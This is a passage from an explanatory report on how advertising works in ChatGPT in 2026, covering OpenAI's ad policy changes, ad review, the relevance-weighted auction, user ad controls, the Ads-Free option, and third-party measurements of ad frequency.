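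Law firms waited longest to become eligible. The general statement about case-by-case approval mentioned legal services, but a more detailed rule further down the page banned them. Search Engine Journal pointed out this contradiction as late as August 12. OpenAI lifted the ban on August 31 for lawyers licensed where their ads appear, according to Webris' *ChatGPT ads open to law firms*. The change covers personal injury and immigration work, which OpenAI had previously listed as examples of prohibited work.

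Some law firms may have advertised before that. In June, a press release on Barchart, *iLawyer Marketing now offers ChatGPT advertising for lawyers*, said that selected partner agencies were already running campaigns for law firms and that the published ban applied only to OpenAI's self-service tool. iLawyer Marketing sells that service, so its claim is weak evidence by itself, but it is plausible because financial brands had also appeared before OpenAI published their categories.

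OpenAI's current ad policy doesn't make clear whether each law firm needs advance approval. The policy allows legal ads "on a limited basis when pre-approved" near the top, but the section on legal services permits them for licensed professionals without mentioning pre-approval, though OpenAI may ask for proof. Outside the United States, OpenAI prohibits all legal ads and generally prohibits healthcare ads, while financial ads need its approval.

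### How OpenAI reviews an ad

Take an American dental clinic that wants to advertise teeth cleaning. OpenAI checks it at three levels:

1. **The advertiser.** When the clinic signs up, OpenAI assesses whether it is a genuine business in an eligible category and looks for signs of fraud. It may ask for proof of a license.
2. **The ad and its landing page.** OpenAI checks the title, text, image and the page that opens after a click. If any of them promotes or meaningfully refers to something barred, it rejects the ad.
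3. **The placement.** Once it has approved the ad, OpenAI still has to keep it out of conversations that the placement policy excludes.

At the second level, a harmless ad from the clinic could still be rejected because of the clinic's website. OpenAI gives the example of a food delivery ad that leads to a page offering alcohol. Automated programs called crawlers inspect the pages, and OpenAI tells advertisers that it doesn't bill these visits as clicks. If OpenAI's systems can't review a page, the ad can't run.

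OpenAI prohibits advertisers from hiding content from reviewers, such as by showing the crawler one page and customers another. It also prohibits deceptive redirects and ads that link directly to a private messaging chat, which it could not inspect. A company that finds customers for other businesses must disclose this before asking for personal details.

Automated systems, including language models, do most of the ad review. OpenAI sends some cases to human reviewers, depending on the severity or risk of the case and the system's confidence. It may also manually review ads in restricted categories. After approving an ad, OpenAI continues to monitor it through user reports and automated measures, and can pause it during an investigation.

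OpenAI acknowledges that "No review system is perfect", but it gives no figures in the policy for how many ads it rejects, how many bad ones get through or how often it places an ad in an excluded conversation. Outsiders therefore know very little about how well the procedure works.

### The version history

The table follows the changelog at the end of the Ad policies. It also includes exact dates from TechWyse for version 1.3, Search Engine Journal for 1.4 and Webris for 1.5.

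| Version | Date in 2026 | Change | Rule affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March | First publication | All |
| 1.1 | April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default | Placement |
| 1.2 | May | New section on standards, review and enforcement | Review |
| 1.3 | July 15 | New section on advertisers; eligible health and finance categories and markets specified | Ad content, advertisers |
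| 1.4 | August 10 | Position on housing and job listings clarified | Ad content |
| 1.5 | August 31 | Legal services permitted in the US | Ad content |
| 1.6 | September | Right to decline ads on grounds of principle, business interest or competition clarified | Ad content |
| 1.7 | November 20 | More detail on placement and advertisers | Placement, advertisers |

OpenAI's changelog describes most of the changes as clarifications, which understates how much changed. It omits the addition of personal health to the sensitive contexts and the arrival of financial advertisers in May. The changelog is therefore less reliable for dating changes in OpenAI's practices than for dating changes in its text.

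### Revenue pressure or a more precise rule?

OpenAI's critics can point to a strong financial motive for admitting new categories of advertisers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cited internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), OpenAI was preparing in the spring to sell shares to the public and had an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year, an average of $200 million a month. By August 31, its ad revenue had reached an annualized $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. OpenAI opened ads to American law firms the same day, though the timing may be a coincidence.

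The direction of the changes also fits this explanation. A more precise rule could have excluded more conversations than the old one. OpenAI added personal health to its list, but the February wording already covered all health topics, so the addition only kept part of an exclusion it was otherwise lifting. The three industries it admitted had all been likely sources of revenue from the start.

OpenAI's own account also has merit. The February rule was crude, and there was little reason to protect someone from a meal kit ad because they had asked about vitamin C. OpenAI had also said in its launch post that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". On the company's podcast, Asad Awan, its head of monetization, ranked user trust above usefulness to users, value to advertisers and revenue, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. That ranking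 is hard to verify, but OpenAI has continued to turn down gambling, alcohol, dating and political ads. If revenue were its only consideration, it would probably have accepted at least some of them by now.

The two explanations are compatible. Greater precision let OpenAI show more ads without placing them beside obviously painful conversations, and the need for revenue made that worth doing within two months of launch. But there is no evidence that the safeguards had matured first. OpenAI published no error rates before or after the April change. Outside counts of ads on health and politics prompts can't supply that evidence because, as Search Engine Journal notes, the largest count used commercial queries, not personal conversations.

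The more precise November rule is also harder to apply. Under the February launch rule, OpenAI's system had to recognize that a question was about health, which is fairly easy. Now it has to recognize that the question is personal, and people don't always reveal that. Someone who has just noticed a numb hand may type only "early signs of multiple sclerosis". With no symptom, diagnosis or particular person in the question, the November rule would probably allow an ad beneath it, which the launch rule would have blocked. Better software would not fully solve this, because the chat may contain nothing to distinguish a frightened person from a student writing an essay.

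## How an ad is chosen for a conversation

Once a conversation passes the placement rules, OpenAI's system picks an approved ad for it, or shows none if none fits. At launch, OpenAI matched ads with the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, and showed the most relevant ad first. It has since described a longer list of signals and an auction in which advertisers' bids also count.

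### What the system reads

To choose an ad, the system starts from the current chat and, according to OpenAI's Help Center, considers the user's intent as well as the subject. For example, an American on the Free plan who asks which running shoes would suit a first half marathon may be shopping. Someone who asks how factories make running shoes is on the same subject but probably isn't shopping.

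The system can also use the user's general location and language settings to choose an ad, so the ad may be in a different language from the chat.

The system reads each ad's title and text and the page it links to. Advertisers can also add context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords their ads would suit. They attach these hints to an ad group, a set of related ads, according to OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*. OpenAI suggests that a plumbing business might have one group for emergency repairs and another for preventive maintenance, since the customers need different things.

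Context hints are looser than exact-match keywords. If a shoe shop's hint is "choosing shoes for a first long race", its ad might appear in a chat that contains none of those words, or not appear in one that contains them all. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, said in an interview for The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that advertisers who simply reused their search ads weren't getting the best results.

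OpenAI's *Engineering* news page lists an October 21 post on how the company built the ad system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), published a day later, describes a system that turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, to find possible ads quickly. A language model with extra training also interprets the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets intent over several messages. If someone asks about running shoes and then writes only "which of those is cheapest?", the system should still be able to tell that the message is about shoes.

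### What personalization adds

When ad personalization is on, OpenAI can also use the person's reactions to earlier ads, their past chats and ChatGPT's memory. If a runner talked about muddy trails last month, an ad for trail shoes might now rank above one for road shoes.

OpenAI's list of personalized signals includes "personalized model responses" in the current chat. ChatGPT might mention trails because it remembers the earlier conversation, and the ad system could then pick up that detail from the answer. Since OpenAI lists these responses only under personalized ads, the system should presumably ignore them when personalization is off, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would separate a remembered detail from the rest of the chat.

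The Help Center article also doesn't answer Senator Markey's question about sensitive chats. In it, OpenAI promises that advertisers never *receive* sensitive information, such as health or political topics. But the article lists past chats as a signal without excluding sensitive ones, so the promise doesn't rule out using a conversation about an eating disorder to choose an ad in a later, unrelated chat.

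### The auction

OpenAI now tells advertisers that it uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the auction in a survey of AI advertising as of May 2026, so OpenAI had documented it by then.

In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Relevance weighting lets a well-matched ad win with a lower bid. OpenAI publishes no formula, so the numbers below are illustrative. They assume the simplest method, multiplying each bid by a relevance score between 0 and 1.

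| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score | Bid needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoe shop | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Just over $2.67 |
| Meal kit company | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Just over $6.75 |
| Sports watch maker | $4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Just over $4.50 |

The shoe shop wins even though its bid is the lowest. It pays the runner-up's score divided by the shop's relevance, 2.4 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.67 a click. If it had bid $4, it would still have paid $2.67. An advertiser therefore has little reason to bid less than it thinks a click is worth, since a lower bid could lose the auction but wouldn't reduce what it pays if it wins.

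In this example, the February rule would have picked the same ad. But if the watch maker raises its bid to $5, its score becomes 3.0 and it wins, paying $4.50. The runner then sees a watch ad even though the shoe ad is a better match. The February rule, read literally, would not have allowed this.

How often this happens depends on the formula. If OpenAI squared the relevance scores before multiplying, the shoe shop would beat the $5 watch bid by 2.43 to 1.8. Outsiders know that bids affect which ad is chosen, but they don't know how much.

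OpenAI introduced the February rule with the words "During the test, we decide", so it described a method without promising to keep it. But the sentence is still in the launch post, and anyone who reads it there would reasonably think that money doesn't affect which ad comes first.

Relevance weighting also makes commercial sense. If the scores in the table were proportional to the chance of a click, the shoe ad would bring in $2.67 × 0.9, or 2.4 units of expected revenue. In an ordinary second-price auction, the meal kit company would win and pay $4, for an expected revenue of only 1.6 units. OpenAI's emphasis on relevance is therefore weak evidence that it puts users ahead of revenue.

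### Views, clicks and purchases

At launch, advertisers paid for every thousand times ChatGPT displayed their ad. OpenAI added payment per click on May 5 (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026) and now recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for conversions (actions like purchases or sign-ups). In one version of this option, they still pay for each click, whether or not the person buys anything. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had emailed advertisers about changes to its maximum-bid settings from November 9.

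A system that ranks bids for views against bids for clicks has to convert them to a common unit. If 1% of viewers click an ad, a bid of $4 per click is worth 4 cents per view, which beats the 3 cents per view from a bid of $30 per thousand views. So OpenAI's system probably has to predict what users will do as well as judge whether the ad fits the chat. That would explain why OpenAI now says it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes". If two ads suit a conversation equally well, the one users are more likely to click would then have the advantage.

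OpenAI runs the whole auction itself. Advertisers and their technology partners submit budgets, bids and ads, and OpenAI's system does the matching. Shomair told The AI Ad Economy that ChatGPT has no real-time bidding, the process many websites use to send details of each page view to outside companies, which bid on it within a fraction of a second. Asad Awan, the head of monetization, said in the same interview that OpenAI has to do the matching itself because it doesn't share the conversation. This is good for privacy because outside bidders don't need to see any part of a chat, but they also can't check how OpenAI scored an ad's relevance.

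### When no ad appears

A conversation can be eligible and still have no ad. There may be no relevant ad, or the advertisers with relevant ads may have spent their budgets. OpenAI publishes no minimum relevance score or minimum price. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT shows its answer without waiting if the ad service is slow or down, so a technical fault could also explain a missing ad. The absence of an ad is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards detected a sensitive chat.

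During the year, ChatGPT seems to have gone from having too little ad space to having too few ads to fill it. In April, some advertisers complained that they couldn't spend as much as they wanted. By November, OpenAI had signed deals with the ad technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. OpenAI's system still controls which ads appear. More advertisers could improve the matches between ads and conversations, but OpenAI could also fill empty space by accepting weaker matches. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) had already reported off-topic ads in August.

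### What separate systems rule out

To support its promise of answer independence, OpenAI says in its Help Center that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter the model's responses, and that the model can't see the ads by default. In the half marathon example, the chat model writes the advice on shoes while another system picks an ad based on the conversation. The app then displays both.

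Some details support this account. If an ad outage doesn't delay the answer, the chat model can't be waiting for an ad before it writes. In April, AI Beat's *ChatGPT ad attribution loop* (2026) summarized an outside analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a browser, which found that ads arrive in the same stream as the answer, but as separate structured objects between pieces of the model's text. Sharing a stream is compatible with separate systems. But the analysis covers only what reaches the browser, so it can't establish what the model read on OpenAI's servers.

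If OpenAI's description is accurate, neither an advertiser's winning bid nor the wording of its ad can influence ChatGPT's answer, but the answer can still influence which ad appears. If ChatGPT recommends a brand and an ad for that brand appears underneath, the ad system may have used the recommendation to choose the ad. A tester who treated every such match as evidence that ads influence answers would therefore report many false positives.

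The one deliberate exception to this separation is when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which makes the ad part of the conversation. ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in future chats if the user has chat history turned on. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT writes about a shared ad, which presumably means that they can't pay for or dictate the reply. The advertiser's text can still influence the reply, because it is part of the model's input.

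### What they cannot rule out

Separate systems prevent an ad from changing the answer above it, but they don't prevent the ad business from influencing how OpenAI builds the model. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and released the one that earned more from ads. That version might ask more follow-up questions about shopping or steer vague conversations toward products, even if it never received an ad as input. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders can't inspect how it chooses between versions. Its incentive to do so could grow, since it is aiming for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

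Companies can also influence answers without buying ads. Qiu and Mei point out that businesses can rewrite their web pages so that AI models cite them more often. A shoe shop, for example, might get into ChatGPT's advice that way, and OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers would still be true.

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four levels: mentioning a product, framing a subject, redirecting what a person does, and shaping their preferences over time. ChatGPT's labeled ads belong to the first level, which is the easiest to see. Framing is harder to detect because an answer can favor a type of product without naming a brand. For example, advice that treats expensive carbon-plated running shoes as the normal choice would help every company that sells them.

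### How to test it

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product | commercial intervention) − P(product | no intervention)

P is the probability that the model recommends a product or the user selects it, with the same user and context in both cases. The version with no intervention is hard to find.

An account without ads can serve as the baseline for measuring the effects of ads within a single chat. Comparing Free with Plus would be a poor test because Plus subscribers have access to stronger models. A better test would compare two Free accounts, one with ads and one on the Ads-Free option, by asking both the same questions in new chats with memory off.

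Suppose ChatGPT names a certain brand in 20% of its answers on the ad-free account. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 300 answers from each account. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 from each. A test with 50 questions could therefore miss a real bias.

Researchers could look for bias in the underlying model, which both accounts would share, by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends companies before and after they start advertising, and comparing them with similar companies that never advertise. If ChatGPT recommended advertisers more often, relative to the other companies, after each model update, that would be suspicious but not proof, since a company that starts buying ads may also be improving its website and getting more press. The best evidence would come from inside OpenAI: the training data, the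 measures it uses to decide which version to release, and a record of whether ad revenue was one of those measures.

The most dramatic claim so far, that OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT's answers for ads before it announced them, falls well short of this standard. It comes from *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, in which the marketing agency Seer Interactive analyzed 206,412 ChatGPT responses tracked for 43 brands between November 14, 2025 and January 22, 2026. Seer's "smoking gun" is that citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 starting around December 1, and that 55.8% of the brands lost visibility before the announcement.

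The answers appear to have changed, but the cause is unclear. Altman's "code red" also came in December and moved staff to improving ChatGPT, which is at least as good an explanation. Seer's baseline was only 17 days long, and the weeks after it included the holiday shopping season. Of the 43 brands, 24 (55.8%) lost visibility, which is close to an even split. Average visibility rose in December, from 41.3% to 46.2%, before it fell.

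Seer did not compare brands that later advertised with brands that didn't, so its figures are not evidence that ad spending affected the answers. The agency also promotes visibility tracking in the same article, which gives it a reason to make the changes sound alarming.

### What advertisers receive

At launch, advertisers received aggregate figures such as views and clicks. OpenAI says their reports now also include spending, average prices and conversions. The Help Center article for users still gives only views and clicks as examples, so the article for advertisers is the better guide to reporting.

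OpenAI gets the conversion figures from advertisers. A shoe shop can put OpenAI's pixel on its website or report sales from its own servers through the Conversions API. OpenAI then matches sales with ads and reports the totals to the shop. In October, OpenAI added integrations with Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, which help businesses send it conversion data from their existing systems, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can also share data from Google Analytics, which measures website traffic.

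These tools let OpenAI learn about what people do outside ChatGPT. In its May post, OpenAI wrote that better measurement would help it show more relevant ads, but its Help Center list of signals for users doesn't mention purchases. OpenAI may use purchase data only to learn general patterns, such as which ads lead to sales, though the list doesn't make this clear.

Press coverage has sometimes confused which way the data moves. The AI Ad Economy cites a spring Adweek headline, "OpenAI is Now Sharing Its Users' Data With Advertisers", while PPC Land described the same privacy policy as letting advertisers send purchase data to OpenAI. PPC Land's description fits the measurement tools better, and neither account shows that advertisers can read chats.

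OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email, precise location or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). This can only apply to what OpenAI itself sends, because clicking an ad opens the advertiser's website, which receives the user's IP address as any website does. AI Beat reports that the ad images come from OpenAI's servers, not the merchant's, so seeing an ad without clicking it apparently reveals less.

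A click can also tell the advertiser something about the conversation. Advertisers can add tracking tags to their links, so the plumbing business can tell whether a visitor came from its ads for emergency repairs. It would not see the chat, but it could guess that the person has a burst pipe. The narrower the ad group, the more an advertiser can infer from a click, which would matter much more for an ad about debt or a medical test. In February, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", but it did not specify how narrow an ad group could be.

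## What a user can do about an ad

Each ad in ChatGPT has a three-dot menu with four commands: Hide ad, Report ad, About this ad and Ask ChatGPT. Users can also open Ads controls in their account settings to choose what data OpenAI may use to select ads and, on the Free plan, whether they get ads.

### Hiding and reporting

A user can select Hide ad to remove an ad, but the next answer can carry another one. *ChatGPT ads are live*, a guide to the launch version by the advertising software company Adthena, describes the command as removing one ad from the current session, so the same ad could presumably return in a later session. OpenAI lists no command for blocking an advertiser or a type of product.

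Hiding an ad can influence later ads, because OpenAI includes "ads you hide or engage with" among its personalization signals. If personalization is off, OpenAI promises not to use ad history, so hiding an ad shouldn't affect later ones. Someone who turns personalization off for privacy therefore also loses this way to signal which ads they dislike. Whether personalization is on or off, OpenAI doesn't add hidden or reported ads to ChatGPT's memory.

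"Report ad" also hides the ad, and sends it to OpenAI's team for review. It is for ads that seem misleading, unsafe or inappropriate, or that break OpenAI's policies. Under the Ad policies, OpenAI may then limit how often the ad runs, require edits, remove it or suspend the advertiser. One user's report can therefore lead OpenAI to remove an ad for everyone, but only if OpenAI agrees with the report. OpenAI doesn't promise to decide by a set time or to tell the user what it decided.

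Reporting probably works best when the fault is in the ad itself. If a meal kit ad appears below a conversation about a parent's death, only the placement is wrong, and a reviewer who can't see the conversation may find no problem. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a report includes the chat. If it does, users should know that before they report an ad in a painful conversation.

Visual ads may be harder to report because they disappear when the picture is ready, and the only hide and report options OpenAI describes are on the ad itself.

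### Finding out why an ad appeared

"About this ad" opens a pop-up that names the sponsor and gives a reason for the ad. *ChatGPT ads hit the Web*, a post by the ad-blocker company AdGuard, shows a version that also has a button for buying an ad-free subscription.

OpenAI doesn't say how specific the reason given for an ad is. Someone who sees an ad for trail shoes might want to know whether it came from today's question or from a chat about muddy trails last month. Adthena describes the explanation as "topic-matched, not personal data", which is too reassuring for an account with personalization on, where past chats can also affect which ads appear.

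### Asking ChatGPT or the advertiser

The Ask ChatGPT option shares the ad with the chat model, so a user who sees a watch ad can ask whether the watch is waterproof or whether a cheaper one would do. This leaves more of a record than hiding the ad, because the exchange becomes part of the chat. OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads when the relevant settings are on, and it doesn't exempt chats about ads, so even skeptical questions about a watch could lead to more watch ads.

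When a user messages an advertiser, as in the Sponsored Agents test, earlier conversations stay private, but the advertiser sees whatever the user types in the new one. For example, someone who asks a watch company whether its heart monitor suits people with an irregular heartbeat may be giving the company the kind of health information that OpenAI promises never to pass on.

The user probably can't take back such a message through ChatGPT's ad settings. OpenAI says deleting ad data clears the ad history and topics, but doesn't mention messages an advertiser has already received. Ask ChatGPT is therefore more private for general questions about a product, though only the seller is likely to know whether, for example, a particular size is in stock.

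### The account settings

The Ads controls panel is available to Free and Go users in countries where ads are running or will be soon. AdGuard reports that users saw a full-screen introduction covering the controls when they first got ads.

**History** lists the ads a user has seen. In OpenAI's launch screenshot, it shows brand names and the times of viewing.

**Topics** shows the subjects OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. At launch the tab was called Interests. A screenshot in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* shows it empty, with a message that interests would be saved there "As you interact and give feedback on ads". OpenAI's current description is broader and could also cover topics taken from chats.

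**Delete ads data** clears both lists but leaves the user's chats in place. OpenAI stops using the deleted data to choose ads but may keep it on its servers for up to 30 days. New ads can start filling the history again. If the ad system can still use past chats, last month's chat about muddy trails could lead to another ad for trail shoes.

**Personalize ads** is the main switch. When it is off, ads still appear, but OpenAI doesn't use other chats, ad history or topics to choose them.

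The **Past chats and memory** switch is narrower. If a user turns off only this switch, OpenAI stops using their earlier conversations and saved memories to choose ads, but still uses their ad history and topics. ChatGPT's memory can stay on, so its answers can still take into account details such as their marathon training.

OpenAI doesn't say in its Help Center article whether the two switches are on by default. Both are on in the article's screenshot, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found personalized ads already on in the teen accounts it created in California, so personalization is probably on by default in the United States. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland will have to opt in, and Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI would treat that consent as its legal basis for using their data. The default in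 other countries is unconfirmed, but users can check it in the panel.

This table shows what each control does, including the Ads-Free option.

| Control | Does it remove ads? | Does it change which ads appear? | Does it delete data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide ad | Only that ad | Possibly, if personalization is on | No |
| Report ad | That ad for the user, and for everyone if OpenAI removes it | Possibly, if personalization is on | No |
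| About this ad | No | No | No |
| Ask ChatGPT | No | Possibly, if OpenAI uses the chat for later ads | No |
| Delete ads data | No | Yes, if OpenAI was using that data | Yes, ad history and topics, within 30 days |
| Turn off Personalize ads | No | Yes | No |
| Turn off Past chats and memory | No | Yes | No |
| Switch to Ads-Free | Yes | No ads to choose | OpenAI doesn't say |

Data Controls has two similar-sounding settings, but turning either of them off doesn't remove or depersonalize the ads in ChatGPT. Marketing Privacy covers OpenAI's own advertising on other services. OpenAI said in an April 30 email that it was sharing limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, with advertising partners to promote its products on platforms like Instagram, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. WIRED found the setting on for two free accounts but not for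 paying users. The other setting, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI use conversations for training.

### How the Ads-Free option works

Free users who want no ads can change their version of the plan:

1. Open Settings and select Ads controls.
2. Select "Change plan to go ad-free".
3. Choose "Reduce message limits".
4. Confirm the change.

The account then has no ads, a lower message limit and fewer tools. OpenAI says image generation and deep research, for example, may be unavailable. Users who reach a limit may see a banner that lets them continue by upgrading or by selecting "Show ads", which returns them to the standard Free plan. They can also switch back in Ads controls at any time.

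The launch post said only that users who opt out of ads would get "fewer daily free messages". According to TechInformed, OpenAI's Help Center was already warning in February that they would also lose some tools, including image generation.

Axios reported on launch day that Go users could make the same trade, but OpenAI offers it only on the Free plan. A Go subscriber would have to switch to Free to use it.

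### How many messages a user loses

OpenAI doesn't publish the message limit for Ads-Free. Windows Report's *You Can Avoid ChatGPT Ads on the Free Plan* noted this in February. In August, a writer who tried the option for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* still found OpenAI "evasive" about the details and wasn't sure the trade was worth it.

The comparison became harder that month, when OpenAI gave Free and Go users unlimited text chats. It kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* mentions Ads-Free. On December 4, the FAQ still listed unlimited everyday text messages on the Free plan.

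The promise probably doesn't include Ads-Free accounts, since OpenAI was still warning of "fewer messages per day" in late October, more than two months after the change. In that case, users now give up more to avoid ads, because they used to accept a lower message limit and now exchange unlimited text chats for a capped number. If the promise does include Ads-Free accounts, their users now lose only tools, and OpenAI's warning is out of date.

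Users may be able to learn more from their own accounts. Engadget's *ChatGPT: What's free in 2026 and what isn't?* reports that free users now have a weekly limit and can see how much of it remains under Usage in the settings. A user could record that figure before and after switching to Ads-Free and compare the two. Counting messages until the limit banner appears would be a more direct test, though the result might not hold for other accounts or later months.

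### The ways of avoiding ads compared

Prices in the table are for the United States in late 2026.

| Method | Price per month | What the user gives up | Available on Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary Chat | $0 | Memory in that chat | Yes |
| Ads-Free option | $0 | Some messages and tools | No |
| Ad blocker on the website | Depends on the blocker | Works less reliably, especially in apps | Yes |
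| Plus | $20 | Only the money | Yes, by upgrading |
| Pro | $100 or more | Only the money | Yes, by upgrading |

Temporary Chat is the simplest way to avoid ads in a single conversation. OpenAI's Help Center article says ads don't appear there, although the Standard-Examiner's *Tech Matters* says they can. The drawback is that ChatGPT can't use anything it remembers about the user, which matters more for a marathon training plan than for a question about vitamin C.

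AdGuard, which sells an ad blocker, expected blockers to remove the launch ads easily from the web version because the ads were in a separate block outside the answer. OpenAI has changed the ad format several times since then. AdGuard also warned that blocking ads inside Android apps would be much harder.

Windows Report suggested using ChatGPT without signing in. This worked in February but became unreliable in April, when ads began to reach logged-out users.

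A person who uses ChatGPT for a few text questions a day would probably lose little by choosing Ads-Free. Someone who regularly makes images would probably need Plus.

### Whether the free choice is a fair one

OpenAI has a reasonable case for giving Ads-Free users less. Running ChatGPT costs money, and these users bring in neither ad nor subscription revenue. Image generation and deep research are plausible places to save, since they probably take more computing power than a short text answer. Users can reverse their decision, and they still get a working chatbot for free.

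The main weakness is that users can't judge the trade before they make it. They know what the ads look like but not how many messages they will lose. The label "Reduce message limits" is accurate, but it doesn't mention tools, and neither does OpenAI's description of the prompt that explains the trade, so a user could discover only afterward that they can't make images.

It is also unclear whether the loss is proportionate to what the ads earn. OpenAI said in August that a billion people used ChatGPT each week, so its annualized ad revenue of $1 billion came to about $1 per user per year. Many of them couldn't see ads, because they paid for an ad-free plan or lived in a country without ads. If only a tenth could, the average for each person who could see ads would still be about $10 a year, or 83 cents a month.

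On those figures, OpenAI could replace the average user's ad revenue with a very small fee. The cheapest ad-free plan costs $20 a month because it also includes stronger models and higher limits, so someone who only wants to remove ads has to pay for those too. The average may understate what OpenAI would lose, because people willing to pay to avoid ads may be worth more to advertisers, and ad revenue is still growing. But the gap between the average ad revenue and $20 is wide enough that a cheaper ad-free plan, or an Ads-Free option for Go, looks feasible.

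The burden falls mostly on people who can't afford $20 a month, the group OpenAI says ads are meant to help. They can have the full free service with ads or a reduced one without them. That still seems better than having no free way to avoid ads, particularly for someone who mainly wants text answers.

*ChatGPT Ads*, a page by the privacy software company Proton, warns that OpenAI's ads fit a familiar pattern in which opt-outs gradually become harder to find. Proton sells privacy products, so it benefits from that concern. So far, the path to Ads-Free doesn't support that prediction, because the steps OpenAI listed in late October are essentially those that Windows Report described in February. But refusing ads has probably become a worse deal, since the standard Free plan gained unlimited text chats and OpenAI didn't explicitly extend them to people who refuse ads.

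## What tests and reported figures show about the rules in practice

OpenAI has published detailed rules for ads in ChatGPT but very few figures on how the rules work in practice. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who entered prompts and counted the ads. Many of them sell services to advertisers, so they benefit if ChatGPT ads look important.

### How often ads appeared

In March 2026, WIRED asked ChatGPT 500 questions in the mobile app on the Free plan. ChatGPT showed an ad for about one in five of the questions that opened a new conversation, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up*.

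Marketing companies have since run much larger tests. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports results from Evertune, which sells a platform for improving how brands appear in AI answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports results from SE Ranking, whose search-marketing software includes a tool for tracking ChatGPT ads. Writesonic, which also sells ad tracking, publishes a daily count in its *AI Ads Index* (2026). Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) covers prompts that the agency monitors for its clients.

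Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers for their academic audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

| Test | Date in 2026 | Sample | How often ads appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, reported by Search Engine Land | March | 500 questions in the mobile app | About 20% of new conversations |
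| Robinson, for Evertune | May 21–June 8 | More than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories | About 13% of responses |
| Seer Interactive | July | Prompts tracked for clients | 77% of responses |
| Deda, for SE Ranking | July 23 | 50,006 commercial prompts in the US | 25.94% of prompts |
| Academic audit, reported by Communicate Online | Published August 5 | More than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts | About 2.8% of conversations |
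| Writesonic | November 30 | 124,361 answers | 15.5% of answers |

The audit's 2.8% is simply the number of ads divided by the number of conversations, so it assumes that no conversation had two.

Little of the difference between the testers' rates is due to chance. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and SE Ranking's sample has a margin of less than half a point. The rates differ mainly because the testers used different prompts, at different times, from different accounts.

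The choice of prompts probably matters most. SE Ranking used only prompts with a commercial purpose, and its ad rate still varied from 12.76% for relationships to 37.68% for business. Evertune's rates ranged from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. Seer tracks the questions its clients most want to appear under, and business software accounted for the largest share of the ads it saw. Advertisers want to appear under the same questions, so an ordinary user should not expect a rate of 77%.

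Seer's figure is also doubtful. The agency first reported a rate of 7.1%, then corrected it to 38%. It describes the later rate of 77% as a rise of 34 points, but a 34-point rise from 38% would give 72%.

Evertune chose the prompts behind the 13% figure, so it doesn't show that the average user sees an ad once in every eight responses, as Robinson writes. People also ask ChatGPT to fix code, explain homework or rewrite an email, and few advertisers are likely to bid on those requests. The rate across all messages may well be below 13%.

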